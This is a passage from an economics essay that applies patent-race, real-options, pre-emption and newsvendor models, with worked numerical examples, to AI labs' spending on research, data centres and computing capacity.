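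Researchers' salaries and computing power rented by the month are closer to Lee and Wilde's cost, because a lab that loses can stop paying for them. A lab that has signed a contract for several years is in a position more like Loury's, even though it still pays monthly. Renting by the month from a hyperscaler moves the commitment to the hyperscaler, which bears the risk that the lab will lose and leave.

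Most AI labs need to spend both up front and as the race continues. Vickers sketched a model in which each firm buys laboratories at the start and then pays researchers until someone wins. Under some simplifying assumptions, a new rival makes firms spend more on both or less on both, because better laboratories make researchers more productive. Vickers could not establish in general which happens. We therefore can't tell from the number of competing AI companies alone whether each will spend more or less than it would with fewer rivals.

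### When rivals can see each other's progress

In either model, a firm can never be ahead. A firm with ten years of research has the same chance of succeeding at any moment as a newcomer with the same budget, which is why Vickers doubted that these were really models of races. Reinganum let firms vary their spending up to a deadline and found that it rises as the deadline approaches. But her model discounts the costs and not the prize, so the prize grows relative to the costs over time. When Vickers discounted both and moved the deadline far into the future, spending became constant and matched Lee and Wilde's.

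*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies races in which experience improves a firm's chances. In its simplest model, research costs a fixed amount per year, and a firm's chance of making the discovery at any given moment rises with the time it has spent on research. One firm could make a profit alone, but two would both lose money if they kept going until discovery. Under these conditions, if one firm has even a tiny head start, the other drops out immediately.

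Suppose both firms carried on. The leader would be the first to have enough experience to make staying worthwhile whatever its rival did. From then on it would never leave, and the follower would have to quit to avoid further losses. The follower can foresee this, so it quits at the start, even if its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's.

The argument fails if the follower can overtake. Suppose research has two stages, each costing a firm $200 billion a year with a 20% annual hazard of completion. With the same $3 trillion prize and 10% discount rate, being alone in the second stage is worth $1.33 trillion, while sharing it with a rival is worth $0.8 trillion. Both firms compete in the first stage because a 20% hazard of gaining $1.33 trillion is worth $267 billion a year, which is more than the research costs. Once one firm completes that stage,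 the follower has at best a 20% hazard of gaining $0.8 trillion. That is worth $160 billion a year, less than the research costs, so the follower quits. Total spending halves from $400 billion to $200 billion a year before either firm has won the prize.

If experience also counts in the first stage, a firm that is slightly behind may stay in the race because, with some luck, it could leapfrog the leader by finishing that stage first. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the follower competes in such cases only while it has some hope of becoming the favourite.

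Leapfrogging can also happen when firms learn of each other's progress late. In another of their models, a firm can take one step per period or sprint, taking two steps at more than double the cost, and its rival finds out only afterwards. A firm one step behind sometimes sprints in the hope of catching up unnoticed, and the leader sometimes sprints to prevent this. A firm two steps behind quits. Suppose the prize is $3 trillion, both firms have six steps to go, one step costs $150 billion and a sprint costs $400 billion. Both firms then sprint and together spend $2.4 trillion over three periods. A firm without a rival would take six periods and spend $0.9 trillion. As the delay in information approaches zero, the lead needed to make a rival quit also approaches zero.

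Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, add a lag between a lab's internal progress and its public release, and find that a longer lag lets a lab build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. The lag seems realistic, since AI labs often have unreleased models better than their public ones. By the earlier paper's logic, secrecy would also keep laggards spending. *Preemption Games with Private Information*, which analyses races where progress is secret and partly random, concludes that firms are most likely to duplicate each other's work early on.

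Christopher Harris and John Vickers analysed a race without luck, in work that Vickers's thesis describes. Two firms take turns moving towards a finishing line. Once one is far enough ahead, the other gives up, and the leader continues at the pace it would choose if it had no rival. A firm can be effectively ahead even when it is further from the line, if it values the prize more, is more patient or does research more efficiently. An incumbent has an additional advantage if it doesn't need the discovery and only has to stop a newcomer from winning.

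When luck also plays a part, firms that fall behind usually slow down rather than quit. Harris and Vickers (1987) found in *Racing with Uncertainty* that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. Vickers's thesis solves an example in which the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead wins, and the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. The two firms' combined spending is 38% lower when one leads by one stage than when they are level. It is 87% lower when the lead is two stages, and the leader then has an 80% chance of completing the next stage first.

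Vickers also modelled a race in which the first firm to complete three stages wins. Spending peaks when both firms have one stage left, at about five times the rate at the start. If one firm has one stage left and the other still has three, combined spending is about 4% of the peak. Against a rival with three stages left, a firm spends more when it has two stages to go than when it has one, because its lead is smaller and the rival is a more serious threat.

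Very high spending could mean that firms are level with each other and believe they are close to the prize. It could equally mean that the prize has grown or that research has become more productive, so a spending boom is not good evidence of how close firms are to the prize.

### How well the races describe AI

AI companies compete for a series of discoveries, and the winner of one may not win the next. Vickers modelled two firms that bid for one cost-saving technology after another, and found that the result depends on how fiercely they compete for customers. If they undercut each other's prices aggressively, the firm with lower costs gains more from the next improvement, so it wins every time and pulls further ahead. If they compete less fiercely and each improvement is modest, the laggard can have more to gain, and the lead changes hands. On this account, a price war among AI labs could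 entrench the leader, even though it would look like healthy competition. But the model leaves out luck, and a lucky research idea might break the pattern.

The race to develop AI may have no finishing line. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a firm's profits as rising continuously with its own technology and falling with its rival's. A lab in second place therefore still earns something from each improvement, which gives it a reason to continue that the patent-race models leave out.

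Knowledge also spreads between labs through publications, departing staff and the study of rivals' products. If losers can imitate the winner, firms have less reason to hurry. For the three firms that pay as they go, if the total value stays at $3 trillion but the winner gets $2 trillion and each loser gets $0.5 trillion, each firm's yearly spending falls from $162 billion to $55 billion, and the expected wait rises from 2.6 years to 4.5.

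Imitation can also reverse the effect of adding rivals. Reinganum gives an example in which imitators earn as much as the innovator, so each of two firms gets 44% of a monopolist's profit and each of three gets 25%. Each firm then spends less when it has more rivals, even though firms pay only until someone succeeds. Firms still do some research, because otherwise there might be nothing to imitate. Once research is under way, imitation may help more when firms are evenly matched. Fang and Denrell (2021), in *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress*, model firms that always try to improve, and find that they make more progress if they start at similar levels than if one starts far ahead.

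AI can speed up AI research, and the effect on spending depends on who has the tools. If all three firms had new tools that doubled the hazard from any given budget, each would raise its spending from $162 billion a year to $598 billion, and the expected wait would fall from 2.6 years to about eight months. Each firm's expected total spending would rise only from $336 billion to $382 billion, because the race would be shorter. No company could expand its data centres that quickly, so the actual increase would be smaller and the wait longer.

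If the leading lab alone had the better tools, its lead would compound and discourage rivals, as happens in contests with many rounds. Total spending could then fall while research was speeding up. Tools that a lab sells to everyone are less likely to have this effect than tools it keeps for itself.

The labs' luck is probably correlated because they use similar methods. If making models larger works for one, it will probably work for the others. Vickers found that fewer firms stay active as their luck becomes more correlated, and that under some conditions those that remain spend more. With perfectly correlated luck, the race is much like one without luck, and a small lead becomes much more valuable.

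The developers that trail the three leading labs have not given up, which is hard to reconcile with models in which a small lead ends the race. They may think they can leapfrog the leaders, or that second or third place will pay well enough. They may also be waiting to learn how large the prize is before deciding whether to quit. If hope of leapfrogging keeps them going, they should cut spending sharply when a rival makes a breakthrough they can't match or copy, but if lower places pay well, they should keep spending.

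## When to build: the value of waiting and the fear of coming second

A company planning a new data centre often doesn't know what the prize is worth, unlike the firms in the patent races described so far. Pindyck's widget factory example shows that waiting to find out can be worth more than building at once. A company that can wait holds a real option, the right but not the obligation to invest later. How long it should wait depends on how uncertain the payoff is and on what a rival might do in the meantime.

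### A firm with no rivals

The standard model comes from Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, who published it in 1986, and it became widely known through Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm can build a project whenever it likes by paying a cost I, which it can never recover. V now stands for what the finished project would be worth today. It changes at random:

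dV = μV dt + σV dz.

Here μ is the expected growth rate of V, or drift, and σ is its volatility, roughly the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. Over a short time dt, the random shock dz has mean zero and variance dt. Economists call this process geometric Brownian motion. The discount rate r must exceed μ, because otherwise the firm would do best to wait forever.

Let F(V) be the value of the option. It pays nothing while the firm holds it, so its expected growth has to provide the whole required return: rF dt = E[dF]. Itô's lemma, the rule for differentiating functions of a random process, turns this into

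½σ²V²F″ + μVF′ − rF = 0.

The solution has the form F = AV^β, where A is a constant and β solves ½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0. One root of this equation is negative and would make the option most valuable when the project is worthless. The other is greater than 1:

β = ½ − μ/σ² + √[(½ − μ/σ²)² + 2r/σ²].

Two conditions at the trigger V*, the value at which the firm builds, determine A and V*. Value matching requires F(V*) = V* − I, because building gives the firm the project minus its cost. Smooth pasting requires F′(V*) = 1, so the curve for waiting meets the line for building without a kink. With a kink, the firm could do better by moving the trigger. Imperial College London's *Real options (Investment options)* (2015), a set of lecture notes, compares this to a rope stretched tightly over a curved surface.

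Smooth pasting gives βAV*^(β−1) = 1, so the option is worth V*/β at the trigger. Value matching then gives V*/β = V* − I, and so

V* = β/(β − 1) × I.

Suppose a data-centre campus costs $10 billion, the discount rate is 8%, and the campus's value has a drift of 2% and a volatility of 40%. Then β is about 1.44, and the firm should wait until the campus is worth about 3.3 times its cost, or $32.6 billion. If it is worth $20 billion today, building now has an NPV of $10 billion, but the option to wait is worth $11.2 billion. If it is worth $10 billion today, its value has about a 41% chance of ever reaching $32.6 billion, so the firm may well never build.

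| Volatility | β | The firm builds when the campus is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | $13.3 billion |
| 20% | 2 | $20 billion |
| 40% | 1.44 | $32.6 billion |
| 60% | 1.25 | $50.7 billion |

Uncertainty makes waiting more valuable because the firm benefits if V rises but doesn't have to build if V falls. Even with no uncertainty, the firm waits a little, since the value of the campus is growing and the cost is not. If the cost of the campus fell by 10% a year, perhaps because chips were getting cheaper, the trigger would rise to 4.7 times the current cost. That calculation assumes cheaper chips don't affect V, but they would probably also force the firm to cut its prices.

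Gradual competition has the opposite effect. Pindyck suggests representing rivals' entry and expansion as slower growth in V. If V shrank by an average of 10% a year because of their new capacity, instead of growing by 2%, the trigger would fall from $32.6 billion to $16.1 billion. The model also leaves out sudden breakthroughs and backlashes. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) adds both to a real-options model of AGI research.

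### A rival who might build first

Suppose two equal firms can each build one of these campuses. A campus is worth V while it is the only one and half of V once both exist. The firm that builds second, the follower, has no rival left that could build first, so it follows the rule for a lone firm. Because it would gain only half of V, it waits until V reaches $65.1 billion.

In general, let s be the follower's share of V, and let q be the share that the first builder, the leader, keeps after the follower arrives. The follower builds at

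V_F = β/(β − 1) × I/s.

Until then, the follower's position is worth

F(V) = (sV_F − I)(V/V_F)^β.

The factor (V/V_F)^β is today's value of a dollar that arrives when V first reaches V_F. At the moment it builds, the leader's position is worth

L(V) = V − I − (1 − q)V_F(V/V_F)^β,

where the last term is the expected loss from the follower's arrival. Mason and Weeds (2009), in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, derive these values in terms of yearly profits. With equal shares, they are:

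| V | Value of leading | Value of following |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| $20.1 billion | $4.1 billion | $4.1 billion |
| $25 billion | $6.8 billion | $5.7 billion |
| $32.6 billion | $10.6 billion | $8.3 billion |

A firm that was guaranteed to go first would wait until V reached $32.6 billion, just like a lone firm, because building earlier would not change when the follower arrives. Without that guarantee, its rival would build slightly before then, since leading is worth more than following. The firm would have to build earlier still to prevent this. This continues until the value of V at which they would build has fallen to $20.1 billion, where leading and following are worth the same, so one firm builds and the other waits. The threat of pre-emption cuts the value of each firm's position at that point to $4.1 billion, while a firm without a rival would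 have an option worth $11.3 billion.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of pre-emption makes leading and following equally valuable in a race between two firms. They also showed that this need not hold with more than two firms, so the result may not carry over exactly to AI. Two unequal firms would not end up equally well off either. The firm that can build more cheaply only has to build before its rival would find it worthwhile to lead, and it keeps the rest of its advantage.

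The leader builds earlier when the follower can expect less. The next table assumes that the two shares still add up to V.

| Follower's share | Leader builds when V is | Follower builds when V is | Value of each firm's position when V is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $32.6 billion | – | $4.1 billion |
| 50% | $20.1 billion | $65 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 25% | $11.7 billion | $130 billion | $0.6 billion |
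| 10% | $10.4 billion | $326 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Nothing | $10 billion | never | zero |

If the follower gets nothing, each firm would rather build at any profit than let the other build first. Competition then eliminates the value of waiting, so the leader builds as soon as V equals I, and the ordinary NPV test is correct. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the follower's payoff is close to zero in the race to AGI. Most of the fall in the trigger, however, happens well before the follower's payoff reaches zero. If the follower can expect a quarter of the market, the leader's trigger is already within 17% of the cost.

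Uncertainty also has much less effect on the leader than on a lone firm. If the follower gets a quarter and volatility rises from 20% to 60%, a lone firm's trigger rises from $20 billion to $50.7 billion, while the leader's rises only from $10.5 billion to $13 billion. Mason and Weeds prove that the leader's trigger has an upper limit however high the volatility, and in this example the limit is $20 billion. So a company may build early in a very uncertain market because it has a rival, even if it understands the risk.

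Many companies can also keep adding capacity instead of building once. *Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) models this case and finds that competition again removes most of the value of waiting, so firms invest when the NPV is barely positive.

*Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* (1999) found that firms in a pre-emption race can be right to invest even when the NPV is negative. This can happen when a company has an existing business to protect. Suppose it can build a campus worth $9 billion for $10 billion, and would lose $2 billion of its current business if a rival built one first. Building leaves it $1 billion worse off, which is better than losing $2 billion. Google's search business might give it a similar reason to spend on AI.

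Demand may also jump past the leader's trigger before anyone has built. Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004) found in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty* that firms may then build simultaneously by mistake. In their example, a project costs 100, and at the current level of demand leading is worth 39, following 28 and building together 14. Each firm wants to lead but they can't coordinate, so each randomises whether to build. More than a quarter of the time they both build, even though both would have been better off if one had waited. A surge in demand for AI could put hyperscalers in the same position.

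### When rivals both hold back

In the data-centre example, a firm that builds is sure to get its campus, whereas a firm that starts a research programme may not succeed. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000, published in a journal in 2002) combines real options with a patent race and finds that rivals may wait longer to invest than a firm with no competitors would.

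In Weeds's model, each of two firms can pay a fixed cost to start research, after which it has a constant hazard rate h of making the discovery. The first to succeed takes the whole prize, whose value follows geometric Brownian motion. A firm that starts first is the only one researching for a while. But its rival could now lose the prize at any moment, which makes waiting riskier, so the rival soon starts too. The two then have equal chances. If the head start would be too short to justify starting early, each firm holds back to avoid setting off the race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone begins the final sprint.

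Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, gives a numerical example in which research costs 100, which we can read as $100 billion. The discount rate is 5%, the prize grows by 2% a year on average, and each active firm has a 10% hazard of success. The formulas in the earlier paper give the prize values at which research would start:

| Volatility of the prize | One company owning both projects starts them at | Two rivals start at | Value lost through rivalry |
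|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $421 billion and $1,720 billion | $161 billion and $397 billion | 70% |
| 35% | $588 billion and $2,060 billion | $994 billion, together | 7% |

The last column compares the value of the two projects to the rivals with their value to a single owner, at the point where the NPV of starting research is zero. At 25% volatility, the fear of coming second makes both rivals start much earlier than would maximise their joint profit. At 35%, they wait longer than a single owner would before starting its first project, and then both start at the same time. Strategic delay can therefore produce a long lull followed by a burst of spending. The rush after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 looks a little like this, but it could also have been a response to evidence of demand.

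Both firms are more likely to hold back when the prize is more volatile, the discount rate is higher or the hazard rate is lower. With a high hazard rate, even a short head start gives the leader a good chance of winning. At 25% volatility, raising the hazard rate from 10% to 50% increases the value lost through rivalry from 70% to 97%. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* also finds that two firms adding capacity in a growing market invest together if demand is volatile enough, or if the market's average growth is close to the risk-free interest rate.

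In Weeds's model, a race to start first remains a possible equilibrium even when joint delay is possible, so restraint is fragile. At 35% volatility, a firm that expected its rival to race would start when the prize reached about $186 billion. Weeds argues that delay is the more reasonable outcome because both firms prefer it. But each firm must trust the other to reason the same way, and AI companies that publicly warn of losing to one another may lack that trust.

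We can apply the same formulas to an AI prize, using the figures from the data-centre example: an 8% discount rate, 2% growth and 40% volatility. Joint delay is possible only if each lab's hazard is below about 6% a year, which means a lab working alone would expect to wait about 17 years or more for AGI. With 60% volatility, joint delay is possible even at a hazard of 50%, or an expected wait of two years. In this range, volatility matters more than whether AGI is two or 17 years away, but nobody can measure the volatility of a prize that doesn't yet exist.

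Other conditions fit AI less well. The follower in Weeds's model catches up as soon as it starts, whereas an AI lab that starts late lacks the leader's experience, staff and customers. Weeds notes that if the hazard rises with accumulated research, the leader's advantage becomes permanent and the incentive to go first gets stronger. Customers' switching costs would have a similar effect. A firm must also be able to see when its rival starts. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a lab can start a research project in secret.

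Most importantly, the leading labs have already started. In Weeds's model, the firms hold back before either has begun, and once one starts, the other soon follows. Joint delay therefore better explains how companies might approach a much larger new commitment, such as a data centre ten times the size of any existing one, than it explains their current spending. Even with such a commitment, a lab with steady revenue loses money by waiting.

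Coming second can also have advantages, which add to the value of waiting. If the first large campus shows whether customers will pay, a rival can wait and build only if they will. It can also buy newer chips. Huisman and colleagues describe a case in which the prospect of a better technology makes following more profitable than leading, so firms wait for each other. Weeds adds that more uncertainty can make the leader invest sooner when it also gains from the follower's investment, as a telephone network gains when another network's customers can call its own. In AI, the leader has little to gain from a follower's investment so far.

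### Paying now for the right to expand

A firm can often buy a real option as well as hold one. Suppose a company can build a campus next year only if it secures land and a grid connection now. The campus will cost $10 billion and will be worth either $14 billion or $6 billion, with equal chances. At a discount rate of 8%, the right to build is worth 0.5 × 4/1.08 = $1.85 billion, because the company builds only in the good case. If the campus could instead be worth $18 billion or $2 billion, its average value would be the same, but the right to build would be worth $3.7 billion.

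If the land and connection cost $2.5 billion, the company should buy them only in the more uncertain case. Building the whole campus today would lose money in both cases. More uncertainty is therefore a reason to spend more early on the right to expand, but to delay the expansion itself. According to Pindyck, oil companies did this in the mid-1980s. After oil prices fell and seemed harder to predict, the companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them.

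Growth options are investments whose main value is that they allow further investment. *Strategic Growth Options* (Kulatilaka and Perotti, 1998) models them in a market with few competitors. In the model, a firm that invests early can better exploit later growth, and its rivals may stay out or leave it a larger share. If this advantage is strong, more uncertainty encourages early investment. This is partly because a firm can sell more at a higher margin when demand rises, so a boom adds more to its profits than a slump takes away. In *Time-to-Market Capability as a Stackelberg Growth Option*, Perotti and Kulatilaka caution that the overall effect of uncertainty is often ambiguous, because a firm that invests early also gives up the option to wait.

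An investment can even lose money on its own and still be worth making. Suppose the first phase of a data centre costs $10 billion and is worth only $8 billion, but lets the company add a $40 billion second phase next year. The second phase will be worth either $60 billion or $20 billion, with equal probability. The right to add it is worth 0.5 × 20/1.08 = $9.3 billion, so the first phase has an overall NPV of $7.3 billion. The project is profitable only because the company can skip the second phase. If it had to commit to both phases at the start, it would expect to lose $2 billion.

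Several recent AI deals include such a freedom:

- In April 2025, Microsoft paused plans for $1 billion of data centres in Licking County, Ohio, but said that it would keep the land.
- In October 2025, AMD and OpenAI announced a deal for up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. OpenAI also received the right to buy AMD shares, in stages that depend partly on how many chips it deploys.
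- In the same month, Meta arranged for funds managed by Blue Owl Capital to own most of its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Meta leases the site for an initial four years, with options to extend.
- In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI, with another $35 billion to follow if certain conditions were met.

These options have a cost. Meta guaranteed part of the value of its site, so it may have to compensate the owners if it leaves. The owners and their lenders bear whatever risk the guarantee doesn't cover, because someone still builds the whole data centre even if the company using it has committed to only four years. The headline value of an AI deal can also be a poor guide to how much its parties expect to spend, because it may include options that nobody will use as well as firm orders.

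*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models the choice from the customer's side, where a business can deploy AI fully, run a small pilot or wait. Full deployment has a cost that the business can't recover, and the system it buys may capture only a fraction of later improvements in AI. If that fraction is small, faster progress can make waiting or a pilot more attractive than full deployment, even though it makes AI more valuable. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the business learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Labs that improve their models quickly might therefore see many trials and few large contracts for a while, which would make it harder for them to tell how much capacity to build.

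The fraction that Tewari considers also differs between parts of a data centre. Land, buildings and a grid connection can serve several generations of chips, while chips bought today gain almost nothing from better chips next year. So a company unsure about demand has a reason to secure sites and power early and order chips late. But if chips are scarce and ordering late would leave the company with none when a competitor launches a better model, it may have to order chips early too. Tewari's model leaves out competition, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the value of waiting would remain with a rival in the market.

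Spending in stages preserves flexibility only if the company would really stop. Once it has promised capacity to customers, guaranteed a supplier's loans or told investors that it will lead the industry, cancelling the next stage may cost more than finishing it. A race makes stopping even harder, because a company that stops gives up its place to a rival. Suppose that, in the two-phase example, not building the second phase would cost the company $25 billion of its existing business. It would then build even in the bad case, where the expansion is worth $20 billion less than it costs. The company would effectively be obliged to expand, so the first phase would no longer be worth its price.

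## Payoffs that jump: thresholds, breakthroughs and bankruptcy

In the real-options examples, the value of a data centre drifted up and down while its owner decided whether to build. The payoff from AI might instead jump because spending crosses a threshold or a breakthrough arrives. A company that expects a jump has to decide how much to bet on it and judge whether it could survive being wrong.

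### When spending has to cross a threshold

Suppose a firm with no rivals receives a prize V if its total spending K reaches a threshold, and nothing otherwise. If it knew the threshold, it would spend exactly that much or nothing, like the company whose customers paid nothing until its capital reached $200 billion.

An AI company doesn't know the threshold. Let F(K) be the probability that the threshold is no higher than K. The firm's expected profit is then

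V·F(K) − K,

and it stops where V·f(K) = 1, where f(K) is the extra chance of success that one more dollar buys. Uncertainty has turned the jump into a curve, so the marginal rule works again.

Suppose the threshold lies somewhere between $0.1 trillion and $10 trillion, and is as likely to fall between $0.2 trillion and $0.4 trillion as between $2 trillion and $4 trillion, or in any other doubling within the range. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. The top of the range is 100 times the bottom, and ln 100 is about 4.6, so with K in trillions of dollars

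F(K) = ln(K/0.1)/4.6 and f(K) = 1/(4.6K).

The best K is therefore V/4.6. For a $10 trillion prize, that means spending about $2.2 trillion, which gives a 67% chance of success and an expected profit of $4.5 trillion.

The firm's spending is still partly all-or-nothing. If the prize V is less than about $1.25 trillion, spending V/4.6 would lose money on average, so the firm spends nothing. When the prize passes that amount, spending jumps from zero to about $270 billion.

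The answer also depends heavily on the assumed range. For the same $10 trillion prize:

| The threshold lies between | Best spending | Chance of success | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 trillion and $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 100% | $9 trillion |
| $0.01 trillion and $10 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 72% | $5.8 trillion |
| $0.1 trillion and $10 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 67% | $4.5 trillion |
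| $0.1 trillion and $100 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 39% | $2.4 trillion |
| $1 trillion and $10 trillion | $4.3 trillion | 64% | $2 trillion |
| $1 trillion and $100 trillion | nothing | – | zero |

In the last row the top of the range is again 100 times the bottom, so V/4.6 still gives $2.2 trillion. But spending that much buys only a 17% chance of success, worth $1.7 trillion, so the firm does better to stay out. The result also depends on the shape of the distribution. If every dollar amount between $0.1 trillion and $10 trillion were equally likely to be the threshold, the firm would spend the full $10 trillion if the prize were slightly larger than that, and nothing if it were slightly smaller. Nobody has good evidence about the range or the shape, so a modeller can justify almost any budget.

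So far the firm has committed its whole budget in advance. If it can instead spend gradually and stop once it crosses the threshold, it should continue as long as the next dollar adds more than a dollar to its expected winnings, given that it has failed so far. In the main example, this means spending up to $10 trillion if necessary. The firm then always wins the prize and spends $2.15 trillion on average, about the same as before. Its expected profit rises from $4.5 trillion to $7.85 trillion. If the threshold could be as high as $100 trillion, the firm would have a 48% chance of succeeding by the time it had spent about $2.8 trillion, and would give up at that point if it had not.

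A firm that has gradually spent $5 trillion without success now knows that the threshold is between $5 trillion and $10 trillion, so at most another $5 trillion will secure a $10 trillion prize. It is right to continue, although this can look reckless from outside because its total spending may reach the value of the prize.

Adding a rival makes the spending wasteful again, as in a contest. Suppose two firms both know that the threshold is $6 trillion, and if both cross it, each has an even chance of winning the $10 trillion prize. Only one can cross profitably, because if both did, each would lose $1 trillion on average. If neither will give way, each spends the $6 trillion with 80% probability in equilibrium. Both firms then spend it 64% of the time, and 4% of the time neither does, even though either could have won the prize alone at a profit.

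It isn't clear that AI has such a threshold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that research spending has roughly logarithmic returns, so each further dollar adds less once a lab is spending $50 billion a year. That resembles the main example, where each doubling of spending adds the same 15 percentage points to the chance of success, but his claim is about model quality rather than revenue. The payoff could still jump if models became able to improve their successors largely unaided. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale as a plan to reach this point and a warning that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals.

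### Breakthroughs that arrive at random

Spending may also have little effect on when the jump comes. In the model by Gries and Naudé, a firm pays a constant research cost each year and keeps reassessing whether to launch its technology, continue researching or give up. The level of profit the technology would earn if launched, Y, changes only through sudden jumps. Breakthroughs raise Y, while backlashes such as new regulation or a technical dead end lower it. Y follows a compound Poisson process, meaning that jumps arrive with a constant hazard rate and have random sizes.

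It launches when Y reaches

Y* = β/(β − 1) × ρ × I(T).

Here I(T) is the firm's total research spending up to time T, with interest, and ρ is the discount rate adjusted for the jumps in profit the firm expects after the launch. The multiple β/(β − 1) has the same form and effect as in the McDonald–Siegel model.

How long that takes depends on the average jump. If jumps arrive at rate λ a year, a fraction p of them are breakthroughs with an average size of u, and the rest are backlashes with an average size of d, potential profit drifts upwards at

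λ[pu − (1 − p)d]

a year, with sizes on a log scale. Suppose there is a jump every two years on average, 70% of jumps are breakthroughs, and an average jump in either direction changes profit by a factor of 1.65. If the firm needs profit to rise tenfold, it will wait 28 years on average. If breakthroughs make up only 60% of jumps, it will wait 56 years, and if they make up half, the expected wait is infinite. If jumps come twice as often, with the original 70%, the wait falls to 14 years.

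Those differences greatly affect the cost. At 5% interest, a programme that costs $100 billion a year will have cost $6.1 trillion after 28 years, but only $2 trillion after 14. So whether AGI is affordable depends on how often breakthroughs come and how far they outweigh backlashes, and we can estimate neither with much confidence. Gries and Naudé's history of the field includes jumps in both directions: a critical British government report in 1973 led funding to collapse, hundreds of AI companies went bankrupt after the boom of the 1980s, and advances in deep learning started another boom in 2006.

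Oddly, the model's threshold Y* rises with past spending, as though the firm had to pay its whole research bill on the day of the launch. But the firm can't recover that money by delaying, so past spending alone shouldn't make it wait for a higher profit. If Y* didn't depend on past spending, firms would launch sooner and long programmes would look better.

Gries and Naudé concluded in 2022 that AGI would probably take too long and cost too much for most private firms to develop. They expected any developer to be a government, such as that of the United States or China, or a very large company, such as Google or Alibaba. They did not put numbers into the model, so this conclusion rests on their judgement of how large and frequent the jumps are rather than on the mathematics alone.

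They were right about the scale, since Wachter and Wachter report that Alphabet alone forecast capex of about $180 billion for 2026, which few companies could match. They were less accurate about who would lead, since two of the three leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began as start-ups. In the model, a firm earns nothing until it launches a finished product, whereas the labs sell each generation of AI models while they work on the next. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic had $16.28 billion of revenue and spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research.

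Anthropic has also used other companies' money. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in those six months, but had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among its investors and suppliers. The prediction partly held, because very large companies pay for much of the work even when a smaller one does the research.

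### Ordering computing power before demand is known

A lab that sells models while it works toward AGI must reserve computing power one or two years ahead, before it knows how much customers will want. This problem is more immediate for the lab than predicting when AGI will arrive.

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will buy one. Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs the firm c_u, and each unused unit costs it c_o. If G(Q) is the probability that demand is no more than Q, the last unit in an order of size Q is useful with probability 1 − G(Q) and wasted with probability G(Q). The firm should increase its order until the two expected costs are equal:

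c_u[1 − G(Q)] = c_o·G(Q), and so G(Q) = c_u/(c_u + c_o).

If a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus, the right-hand side is 9/10, and the firm orders enough capacity to meet demand in 90% of cases. It will have unused capacity in those cases even though it ordered the right amount.

We measure demand by the yearly cost of buying the computing power to serve it. Suppose demand is lognormally distributed, with a median of $100 billion and a 10% chance of exceeding $300 billion.

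| Cost of a shortage relative to a surplus | Order enough for this percentile | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 90th | $300 billion |
| 3 to 1 | 75th | $178 billion |
| 1 to 1 | 50th | $100 billion |
| 1 to 3 | 25th | $56 billion |
| 1 to 9 | 10th | $33 billion |

Two companies with the same forecasts could place orders that differ by a factor of nine just because they disagree about which mistake is worse.

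On the podcast, Amodei supposed, in rough figures, that $50 billion of computing power used to serve customers would bring in $150 billion of revenue. Each dollar of missing capacity would then cost $2 in lost profit and each dollar of surplus would cost $1, so the rule gives the 67th percentile. For the ratio to reach nine to one, each dollar of shortage would have to cost a further $7, for example because customers leave and never return. A loss that large isn't implausible in a winner-take-most market.

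A lab can also use spare capacity for research. If a dollar of surplus does 60 cents' worth of research, the lab loses only 40 cents, and the best order rises to the 83rd percentile. A lab that runs short can sometimes rent more at the last minute. Anthropic did so in the third quarter of 2026, and the expense turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

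Only part of the $5 billion was a cost of being short, because the company would have had to pay for the capacity even if it had reserved it early. If early reservation would have cost $3 billion, each dollar of missing capacity cost an extra 67 cents, less than the dollar lost on each dollar of unused capacity. A lab that could always rent at that price should reserve only enough for the 40th percentile. But it can't count on this in a race, since its rivals are likely to run short at the same time.

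The right to cancel a contract lowers the cost of buying too much capacity. PitchBook (2026) describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic stopped needing the capacity, it could cancel and pay only about $3.75 billion more. But SpaceX, which owns a competing lab, could also cancel, and PitchBook estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

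### A firm that can't survive a large mistake

The newsvendor rule counts every dollar of loss equally. That suits a seller who will still be in business the next day, but one bad order might bankrupt an AI company.

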